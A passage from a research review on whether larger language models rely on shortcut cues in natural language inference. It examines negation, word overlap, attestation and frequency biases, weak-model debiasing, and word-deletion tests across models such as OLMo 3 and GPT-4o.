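Yuan and colleagues tried to measure such failures by checking whether steps in a response contradicted one another. They used an NLI classifier, which detected contradictions in more than half of most models' responses. If that classifier treats negation as a sign of contradiction, it will overcount contradictions in responses that discuss the phrases with "not".

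*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found a similar partial benefit in models that process both images and text. It examined 375 cases in which a larger model had done worse than a smaller one. With step-by-step prompting, the typical gap disappeared, and the larger model did better in 101 cases but remained clearly behind in 96. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, since the larger model was likely to do better when retested on cases chosen because it had done badly.

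### Results on newer models

GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 are several generations old as of late 2026, so their scores are not a substitute for those of current models. Newer experiments address parts of the question but have different designs.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two newer decoders on a small part of MNLI and then tested them on HANS. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.9% of the entailed pairs right and 39.2% of the non-entailed ones. Qwen 2.5 7B got 99.2% and 45.1%. Both models scored at least 92% on ordinary MNLI items. The closely related LLaMA-3 8B got 59% of the non-entailed pairs right in Shortcut Suite without fine-tuning. This suggests that a little MNLI training can strengthen the overlap heuristic in a large decoder, as Utama and colleagues found for RoBERTa-large, although the two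 Llama tests used different model versions and prompts.

Advice in the prompt did little to prevent reliance on shortcuts. When Gao and colleagues added a statement of the right principle to every training example, accuracy on non-entailed examples rose by 3 points in Llama and fell by 2 in Qwen. When they also discouraged the model from fitting the data under a misleading principle, accuracy rose by 8 points in Llama and 5 in Qwen.

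SEA-NLI, the set of items about Southeast Asian culture, provides indirect evidence about whether a prompted model relies on word overlap. Chomphooyod and colleagues tried a rule that predicts entailment for the pairs with the most overlap, contradiction for the middle group and neutral for the rest. It had a weighted F1 of 54.1 on the normal set and 39.7 on the hard set. Gemma-3-27B scored 86.8 and 76.5, so it must have used much more than overlap. It may still have used overlap on items where the other information was unclear.

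The wording of a negation still affects prompted models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". It also summarises a 2023 study of GPT-3 and related models, in which larger models were no better than smaller ones at detecting negation, or were worse, unless they had received instruction training. Training may therefore explain differences between model families, but the study concerns models that ignore negation, not ones that give it too much weight. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the prompted models of 2026 by deleting words from the sentences instead of adding them.

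## Memory and word frequency as subtler cues

Larger models that no longer treat "never" as a sign of contradiction may still be relying on subtler cues instead of the premise, such as whether they have memorized the hypothesis as a fact or how common its words are. Large models use both cues, but there is little evidence that larger models use them more.

### What would prove the claim

To show that larger models replace crude cues with subtler ones, a study would need to find that a subtle cue predicts errors more strongly in larger models. The models should come from one family and share the same training data. The larger models should also rely less on a crude cue such as negation, because otherwise they have only added a cue.

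The models' accuracy should also be comparable, as an invented two-label example shows:

| Invented model | Accuracy where the cue agrees with the label (%) | Accuracy where it opposes the label (%) | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Large | 90 | 78 | 12 |

The large model's HEUR score is three times the small model's, but this doesn't prove that the large model relies more on these cues, because the small model is too close to guessing to have a high score. Researchers could compare the fully trained small model with an early version of the large one that has the same overall accuracy.

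### Judging a hypothesis by memory

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied two biases in prompted models. Attestation bias is the tendency to judge that a premise entails a hypothesis because the model has memorized the hypothesis as true. Relative frequency bias is the tendency to judge that the premise entails the hypothesis when the premise's predicate (the verb phrase that links its two names) is rarer than the hypothesis's.

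The experiments tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B with four worked examples in the prompt. All three models are several generations old as of late 2026. Most of the experiments used 1,784 sentence pairs from the Levy/Holt dataset. Both sentences in a pair link the same two names, and the entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but owning a company doesn't entail having bought it.

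To find out what a model remembered, McKenna and colleagues gave it the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the predicate in each premise with a random one that suited the same kinds of names. For example, with the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", they changed the premise from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails it, to "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't. The hypothesis is still true, so a model that relies on memory will answer "entailment".

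With random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the hypotheses it remembered as true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its error rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

A manual check found that 9.6% of the new pairs were entailments after all. These pairs could explain most of GPT-3.5's 22-point gap only if nearly all of them had hypotheses that the model had memorized as true.

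Names seem to be important for retrieving these memories. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the same holds for any other exporter and product. But when McKenna and colleagues changed the names, the models recognised fewer of the true entailments:

| Names in the pair | LLaMA (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | PaLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
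| Rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

All three models did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the less able the model is to draw new inferences about it. Common names may also produce sentences that a model recognises as false, which would be another effect of memory.

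### Judging a hypothesis by how common its words are

McKenna and colleagues used Google's counts of phrases in books to estimate how often each predicate appeared in the models' training data. "Consists chiefly of" is rarer than "contains", so the frequency rule predicts that "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol" and that the reverse doesn't hold. Both predictions are correct, although the rule doesn't use the predicates' meanings.

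They tested this bias with random premises and with placeholders instead of names, so the models had almost no memorized text to draw on. Wrong "entailment" answers were still more common when the premise had the rarer predicate, by a factor of 1.6 for LLaMA, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM.

McKenna and colleagues also divided the original pairs by whether each bias gave the right answer. On their scale, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100:

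| Model | Memory agrees with label | Memory opposes label | Frequency agrees with label | Frequency opposes label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

Memory had a much larger effect than frequency. With placeholders, the gap due to memory shrank in all three models, while the average gap due to frequency grew from 10 to 16 points. The models may therefore fall back on frequency when they have no memory to use. Results were less uniform on RTE-1, an older and more varied NLI dataset, where GPT-3.5 lost 37 points when memory opposed the label but PaLM lost only 4.

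GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller test. Its F1 score was 14.8 points above a random baseline when its memory matched the label and 5.6 points above the baseline when its memory conflicted with it. McKenna and colleagues estimated GPT-4's memory from the other three models' answers, so this result is less precise.

The study doesn't vary size within a family, since it includes only the largest LLaMA and PaLM models. Comparing its three main models also doesn't support the claim that larger models rely more on memory. PaLM had more than eight times as many parameters as LLaMA but a smaller memory gap on Levy/Holt (48 points, compared with 57). McKenna and colleagues cite research showing that larger models memorise more of their training data, which makes the claim plausible. But a model that remembers more facts doesn't necessarily rely on them more when given a premise.

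### How attestation differs from hypothesis-only cues

A model with attestation bias and a hypothesis-only classifier both reach an answer without the premise, but they use different information. Poliak and colleagues' classifiers learned from a given dataset's labelled items which words went with each label. McKenna and colleagues found attestation bias in LLaMA and PaLM, which had no training beyond pretraining, so pretraining is its most likely source.

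The two kinds of cue should therefore matter in different datasets. Attestation can affect items about real people, companies and places, but a model can't have memorized whether "Nobody is in a pool" is true, because the answer depends on which pool is meant. Memorized facts therefore probably explain little of the 72% accuracy of hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI, although McKenna and colleagues suggest that they may have helped some earlier classifiers.

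### Evidence from newer models

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, provide a comparison within one family. They divided Levy/Holt by whether frequency gave the right answer and tested two sizes of Llama 3, before and after fine-tuning on extra inference data:

| Llama 3 model | Fine-tuning | Frequency agrees with label | Frequency opposes label | Gap |
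|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | none | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| 70 billion | none | 84.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
| 8 billion | extra inference data | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| 70 billion | extra inference data | 85.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 |

Without fine-tuning, the larger model has a slightly bigger gap between the two halves, but it also scores higher on both. If random guessing scores 50 on this measure, the larger model kept 60% of its above-chance score when frequency opposed the label, and the smaller one kept 49%. The fine-tuned models are easier to compare because they score almost the same where frequency helps. The larger one lost 7 fewer points where frequency opposed the label, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. This is only one pair of models, and the larger one may understand the harder items better.

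Cheng, Li and colleagues designed the extra data to reduce attestation bias (*Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, 2025). It consists of valid inferences about things that aren't true, so memory doesn't help. But training against one cue can evidently strengthen another, since the frequency gap grew in all four models that the 2025 frequency study fine-tuned on this data. Most of the 8-billion-parameter model's improvement was on items where frequency gave the right answer.

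Word frequency partly reflects entailment, because general verbs tend to be more common than specific ones and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "whisper" entails "talk". In WordNet, a dictionary database that links such words, the general verbs were about three times as frequent as the specific ones. The cue is much weaker in MNLI than in Levy/Holt. In MNLI entailments, the hypothesis's predicates were on average only 5% more frequent than the premise's, compared with more than twice as frequent in Levy/Holt entailments.

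*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to work around attestation bias by exploiting it, which leaves the bias in the model. The method has a model turn the premise into several alternatives that it has memorized as true, answer the entailment question for each one, and combine the answers.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the pretraining data of OLMo 2 for benchmark text. They found premises from 21% of MNLI items and 72% of items in the first round of ANLI, but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses. They compared how well models coped with damaged versions of items whose premises were in the data and items whose premises weren't. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions. This is evidence against memorisation of test items, but not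 against attestation bias, because a model can know a fact without having read the exact sentence in the test item. They also note that many biomedical questions in another benchmark can be answered from knowledge alone.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched back and forth during pretraining between following what sounds true and following what is true. In its test, the prompt contains obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and the model then judges surprising truths and common misconceptions. Comparing two model sizes at a single point in training could therefore show a misleading trend if the models are in different phases.

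### Using a weak model to find the cues

Some training methods try to remove cues that nobody has named. They treat whatever a weak model learns as the bias, on the premise that weak models find simple cues first, and discourage a stronger model from learning the same thing. A common version multiplies the two models' probabilities during training:

combined probability of a label ∝ main model's probability × weak model's probability

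Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the weak model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other labels 5% each, while the main model gives all three labels equal probability. If contradiction is correct, the combined loss is only about 0.1, so training on the item changes the main model little. If entailment is correct, the loss is about 3, and the main model changes much more. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

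In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used as their weak model a copy of BERT-base trained for only three passes through 2,000 MNLI items. To check that a briefly trained model would learn cues first, they added an artificial code to 30% of MNLI hypotheses. The code matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT's accuracy was 100% on test items whose code matched the correct label and almost 0% on items whose code did not.

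The briefly trained models also picked up real cues. Across ten runs, they usually classified correctly 72% to 77% of the items that a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 48% to 50% of the others. *Learning from others' mistakes* describes similar evidence from the 1,000 training items that a weak model got wrong with the most confidence. Many of these errors fitted the known negation and word-overlap cues, but the analysis did not include a search for new ones.

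General debiasing methods can reduce a model's reliance on both word overlap and hypothesis-only cues. Utama and colleagues' method raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 61.5% to between 67% and 70%, about as much as methods designed specifically for word overlap. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained BERT-base together with a weaker model that ignores word order. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS and from 75.6% to 77.6% on MNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Using a hypothesis-only classifier as the weaker model raised accuracy on those MNLI items to 79.8%, about twice the gain.

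A weak model can also detect some cues that combine features. In one of Clark and colleagues' experiments with images of digits, two colours in separate places revealed the label only in combination. Their method raised accuracy from 88.8% to 92.4% on test images without this cue.

### Cues that only a strong model can use

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some biases may not be simple. They expect complex ones to cause less trouble because models are less likely to learn them. That may be true of BERT-base, but the claim about larger models is that they can learn cues that smaller ones can't.

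Attestation is a likely example. A model that ignores word order and has learned only from MNLI is unlikely to encode who owns YouTube. It would make no strong prediction on an item that depends on this fact, so the method would not discourage the main model from relying on memorized facts. A briefly trained copy of the main model is more promising because its pretraining is the same and it could use the same facts. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Utama and colleagues tested attestation or relative frequency.

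Making the weak model stronger creates a different problem, because it then learns part of the real task. When Clark and colleagues used the same model in both roles, the main model often did worse than with ordinary training. They also got no improvement on MNLI when they used BERT's lower layers as the weak model. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) reports better results with a bias model built from the main model's own shallow layers, so the details of the method evidently matter. Either way, the choice of weak model determines what counts as a cue.

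### Looking for an unknown cue

AFLite also finds items that are predictable from unnamed cues, but it doesn't identify the feature that makes them predictable. For large models, it may be better to start with items that they confidently get wrong and smaller models in the same family get right. If many of these items share a feature, researchers can change that feature without changing the correct label, as McKenna and colleagues did with names, and see whether the models' answers change. They should then repeat the test on new items, because a search through enough features will find some that fit the original errors by chance.

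McKenna and colleagues found that the two biases they studied did not fully explain the models' performance, and they attribute the rest to either undiscovered biases or genuine inference. Unexplained errors are similarly ambiguous. Every model makes some, and anyone could attribute them to a subtle, undiscovered cue, so they support the claim about larger models only once someone has identified the cue and tested it.

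## Deleting words and writing new test items

Researchers can test for a cue without first identifying it. They can delete words that a reader would need, such as all the nouns, and check whether a model still gives the right label. If it often does, something in the remaining words must predict the label.

In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues found that BERT-base labelled 83.7% of ordinary MNLI items correctly and still got 69.8% right without nouns, even though some hypotheses then read like "Every single is a." RoBERTa-large's accuracy dropped much more on the first round of ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models, from 73.8% to 43.7%. The same group extended the test to eight language tasks in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022). RoBERTa-base fell from 87.9% to 72.9% on MNLI, so both base-sized encoders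 kept about 72% of their above-chance accuracy.

### The 2026 experiments

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments with eight language models. They ran four open models themselves: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B. The other four ran on providers' servers: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. Each task had a single prompt, so a different wording could change the absolute scores.

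The study used 19 ways of damaging the input. Applied to the SNLI hypothesis about the woman and her sticks, the main ones give:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |
| Nouns removed | A is not taking for any of her. |
| Verbs removed | A woman not money for any of her sticks. |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | woman is taking money sticks |
| Words shuffled | any not sticks is A her money of taking woman for |

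Each of these changes applies to both the premise and the hypothesis. Another removes the premise and leaves the hypothesis intact.

Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items, compared with 52% normally. Where they could, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore recentred the scores, using the correction for each answer's average described earlier. With invented scores (logarithms of the answer probabilities), it works like this:

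| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for one item | −0.9 | −0.6 | −3.2 |
| Average over all items | −1.5 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| Recentred scores | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Neutral gets the highest raw score for this item, but the model scores neutral highest for nearly every item. Its entailment score is unusually high here, so the recentred answer is entailment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained share on MNLI without nouns was 22% from its raw answers and 49% after recentring. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 don't provide the scores needed for recentring, so their results come from raw answers and may be too low.

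### What survives without nouns or verbs

The table gives each system's retained share, the fraction of its above-chance accuracy that remains after the change. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| System | MNLI, no nouns (%) | ANLI, no nouns (%) | MNLI, no verbs (%) | ANLI, no verbs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | 81 | 66 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 79 | 49 |
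| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 71 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 64 | 58 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 66 | 56 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 | 60 | 68 |

Without nouns, every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. RoBERTa, which is base-sized in the MNLI test and large in the ANLI test, follows the same pattern as models a hundred times bigger. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the gap comes from the datasets more than from the models, because MNLI has cues that remain after the nouns are deleted.

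That is probably part of the explanation, but ANLI items may also depend more on their nouns, since many involve names and facts from Wikipedia. When the models saw only the hypothesis, with its nouns intact, GPT-4o kept 37% of its above-chance accuracy on ANLI and 26% on MNLI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer also kept more on ANLI. If MNLI's advantage came only from information in the hypothesis, these models should have kept more on MNLI in this test too.

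As with hypothesis-only tests, a high retained share doesn't show that the model ignores the missing words when it has them.

### OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters

The two OLMo 3 models provide the cleanest size comparison in the study. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that both sizes were trained on the same data mixes in pretraining and in midtraining, a shorter later stage on selected text. But a final stage on long documents used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one, and the larger model combines the weights of two midtraining runs. These differences are small compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

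| Change | MNLI, 7B (%) | MNLI, 32B (%) | ANLI, 7B (%) | ANLI, 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 68 | 70 | 14 | 19 |
| Verbs removed | 76 | 79 | 50 | 49 |
| Words shuffled | 52 | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 33 | 38 | 13 | 8 |
| Premise removed | 32 | 39 | 24 | 30 |

Most of these shares differ little between the two models, even though the larger one has more than four times as many parameters. The 5-point gap on ANLI without nouns is about one standard error, given 3,200 items in all, so it could easily be chance. The clearest difference is on MNLI without the premise, where the larger model kept 7 points more. It may use cues in the hypothesis more effectively, or it may have learned more about which statements are likely to be true.

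The larger model did score ten points higher on intact ANLI items. A model can therefore get better at difficult inferences while still keeping about the same share of its accuracy when words are deleted from the items.

### Easy and hard items

Comparing items within MNLI avoids the differences between MNLI and ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the easy and hard items from their hypothesis-only classifier's split of MNLI and calculated

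easy-hard gap = accuracy lost on hard items − accuracy lost on easy items

A positive gap means that the easy items survived the damage better, as one would expect if the model was using the cues that the classifier had found. For OLMo 3, the gaps on MNLI were larger in the 32B model:

| Change | Gap, 7B (points) | Gap, 32B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Words shuffled | 6.7 | 10.2 |
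| Premise removed | 17.0 | 18.1 |

MNLI's development set has nearly 10,000 items, so the differences of 3.5 points are probably not due to chance. On their own, they would suggest that the larger model uses hypothesis cues slightly more.

When only nouns and verbs remained, the gap reversed, and easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones in both OLMo 3 models and in Qwen3.8-27B. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes function words, the small words that hold a sentence together, including "not", "no" and "never". Removing nouns leaves those words in place. An item that was easy because of "not" therefore loses its advantage when only nouns and verbs are kept. In the example, "woman is taking money sticks" no longer has the word that pointed to contradiction.

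Other results in the study point to negation. Standard part-of-speech tags class "not" and "never" as adverbs. Keeping adverbs in the input as well as nouns and verbs raised the four open models' retained shares by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but only 1 to 5 points on ANLI. Keeping adjectives instead raised the shares by 16 to 19 points on MNLI and 5 to 15 on ANLI, a much smaller difference between the two datasets. Adverbs also mattered to BERT-base in 2021. Removing them from the MNLI test items lowered its score by 11.3 points, while removing verbs lowered it by 9.8, although the items contained more than three times as many verbs as adverbs.

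None of this proves that the models misuse negation, since removing "not" also changes a sentence's meaning. The tags also class "nobody" and "nothing" as nouns, so both words disappear when nouns are removed and stay when only nouns and verbs are kept. These tests therefore can't isolate the two words' effect.

### The 368 new items

To get test items that no model could have been trained on, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and discarded any that shared a run of 13 words with OLMo's pretraining data. Two models outside the comparison, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, then wrote hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, the models followed MNLI's original instructions and were given examples from its training data. For the cue-free style, they were told to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

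Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. The final set has 168 MNLI-style items, 148 cue-free items, and 52 pairs made from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MNLI, got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right and 41.9% of the cue-free ones. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

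| Model | Intact, MNLI-style / cue-free (%) | Easy-hard gap without nouns, MNLI-style (points) | Kept without nouns, MNLI-style / cue-free (%) | Kept with only nouns and verbs, MNLI-style / cue-free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 / 97 | 16.0 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99 / 98 | 10.9 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98 / 95 | 17.8 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 99 / 98 | 18.5 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
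| GPT-4o | 98 / 95 | 17.1 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99 / 97 | 17.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98 / 93 | 28.1 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 98 / 94 | 22.7 | 50 / 42 | – |

Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. With only nouns and verbs, the seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. This would be expected if the advantage of MNLI-style items comes from their function words.

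The sets are small, so the consistency across models is more persuasive than any one difference. The standard error for one model's difference between the two styles is roughly 8 points, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4-point advantage without nouns could easily be chance, but Qwen's 25-point advantage could not easily be. All eight models answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. Most items had a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which could help a model when only nouns and verbs remain.

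On these items, the larger OLMo 3 model had a smaller easy-hard gap than the smaller model (10.9 points against 17.8), the opposite of the result on MNLI. The 95% interval for the 10.9-point gap includes zero, so the larger model may have no gap at all. Together, the two results don't show a consistent trend with size.

All eight models, including the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, got 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free items right. Yet the same models retained more accuracy where MNLI's cues remained. A model can evidently both draw inferences and exploit cues, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. The high scores on the cue-free items don't mean that the models could solve nearly any NLI item, because the set kept only items on which the volunteers' labels matched the intended one, and those tend to be clear.

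### Whether the models had memorised MNLI

A model might still label an MNLI item correctly after words are deleted because it remembers the original. The new items are the best evidence that this isn't the main explanation. When nouns were deleted, every model kept about as much of its performance on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI, or more, although it couldn't have seen the new items before.

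The other checks support the same conclusion, but with less certainty. OLMo's pretraining data contain many more premises from ANLI's first two rounds than from MNLI, yet the models handle damaged MNLI items better. Whether a premise appeared in the data also made no clear difference. In another check, Qwen3.8-27B restored a hidden word in 43% to 70% of sentence-pair items, but mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the success rate fell to between 23% and 35% and was about the same on ANLI as on MNLI.

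A third check used the probabilities that a model gives to the least likely words in a text, which tend to be higher for text it has seen. OLMo 3 32B gave these words the highest probabilities in ANLI's first two rounds. Those rounds use Wikipedia passages, so the model may have seen the passages but not the test items.

OLMo 3 may also have learned MNLI's cues from labelled training items. Its midtraining data include 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. The original version, from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), includes up to 30,000 training items each from MNLI, SNLI and ANLI. A larger version, from *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), also contains ANLI. Ettinger and colleagues reused a Flan subset prepared for OLMo 2. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the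 developers had removed Flan documents that overlapped with the tasks in their evaluation suite, but this filter would not remove NLI training items in general.

Both OLMo 3 models therefore probably trained on some labelled NLI items before anyone prompted them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not have detected this with their word-sequence counts, because the counts covered OLMo 2's pretraining data, while *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists Flan in the separate midtraining mix. The counts also sampled only two runs of 13 words from each sentence or passage, and would miss paraphrases.

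Even without memorising the test, a model could learn from such training that "never" tends to mark a contradiction, much as BERT did from fine-tuning. This affects any comparison between encoders and prompted models, because a prompted model may also have had supervised NLI training. It affects the comparison between the two OLMo 3 sizes less, since both used the same mix.

Examples in the prompt had much less effect than training. RoBERTa-base scored 72.8% on MNLI items without nouns after ordinary training, and 77.7% when its training items had no nouns either. Five examples without nouns worked no better for OLMo 3 on MNLI than five ordinary ones. The 32B model kept 72% with either kind.

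### The hosted models and Grok 4.7

On MNLI itself, the hosted models mostly did not show the expected advantage for easy items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a clear gap only when the premise was missing (7.9 points), and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 had no clear gap. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were missing. Muse Glimmer, though an open model, showed the advantage only for some kinds of deletion.

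GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 answered a sample of 2,000 MNLI items. A sample that small could miss a gap of two or three points, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's large gap in the other direction. The models may use cues that a word-based classifier can't find, such as overlap between the two sentences, or they may have memorised part of MNLI, which can't be ruled out because their training data aren't public. But all four hosted models showed a gap of 17 to 28 points on the new MNLI-style items, so they can use the same kind of cue.

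Without nouns, Grok 4.7 is the only system that didn't keep a far larger share on MNLI than on ANLI (43% against 38%). Reasoning before answering might reduce a model's dependence on cues. But this is one model, tested on the first 400 items of each task and scored on raw answers, and the standard error of each share is around 6 points. On the new items, Grok kept more on the MNLI-style items, as the other systems did, and had the second-largest easy-hard gap.

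### Robustness without hypothesis cues

A model can also answer correctly from damaged text because it has already learned the answer. To examine this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies evidence passages with each question, and damaged only the passages. A classifier given only the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, slightly less than the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer, so the questions have no obvious cues.

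The models tended to answer yes when the evidence was poor, so the study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to a random one whose answer is no. Guessing gives 50%. With no evidence, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. On MNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% with only the hypothesis.

The models also didn't depend on function words in BioASQ as they did in MNLI. With only the nouns and verbs of the evidence, they kept 83% to 96% on BioASQ, compared with 38% to 47% on MNLI. Biomedical knowledge is the most likely reason, since the models hardly needed the evidence. Good performance after words are deleted is therefore not a sign of annotation artifacts unless another result, such as the easy-hard comparison, links the two.

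Differences in knowledge also make it harder to compare model sizes. Without evidence, OLMo 3 32B kept 77% on BioASQ and the 7B model kept 64%, presumably because the larger model knows more biology and medicine. On the same AUC measure, they kept 51% and 41% on MNLI with only the hypothesis. Knowledge may also explain some of that 10-point difference, since a model that knows more about the world can better judge which hypotheses are likely to be true.
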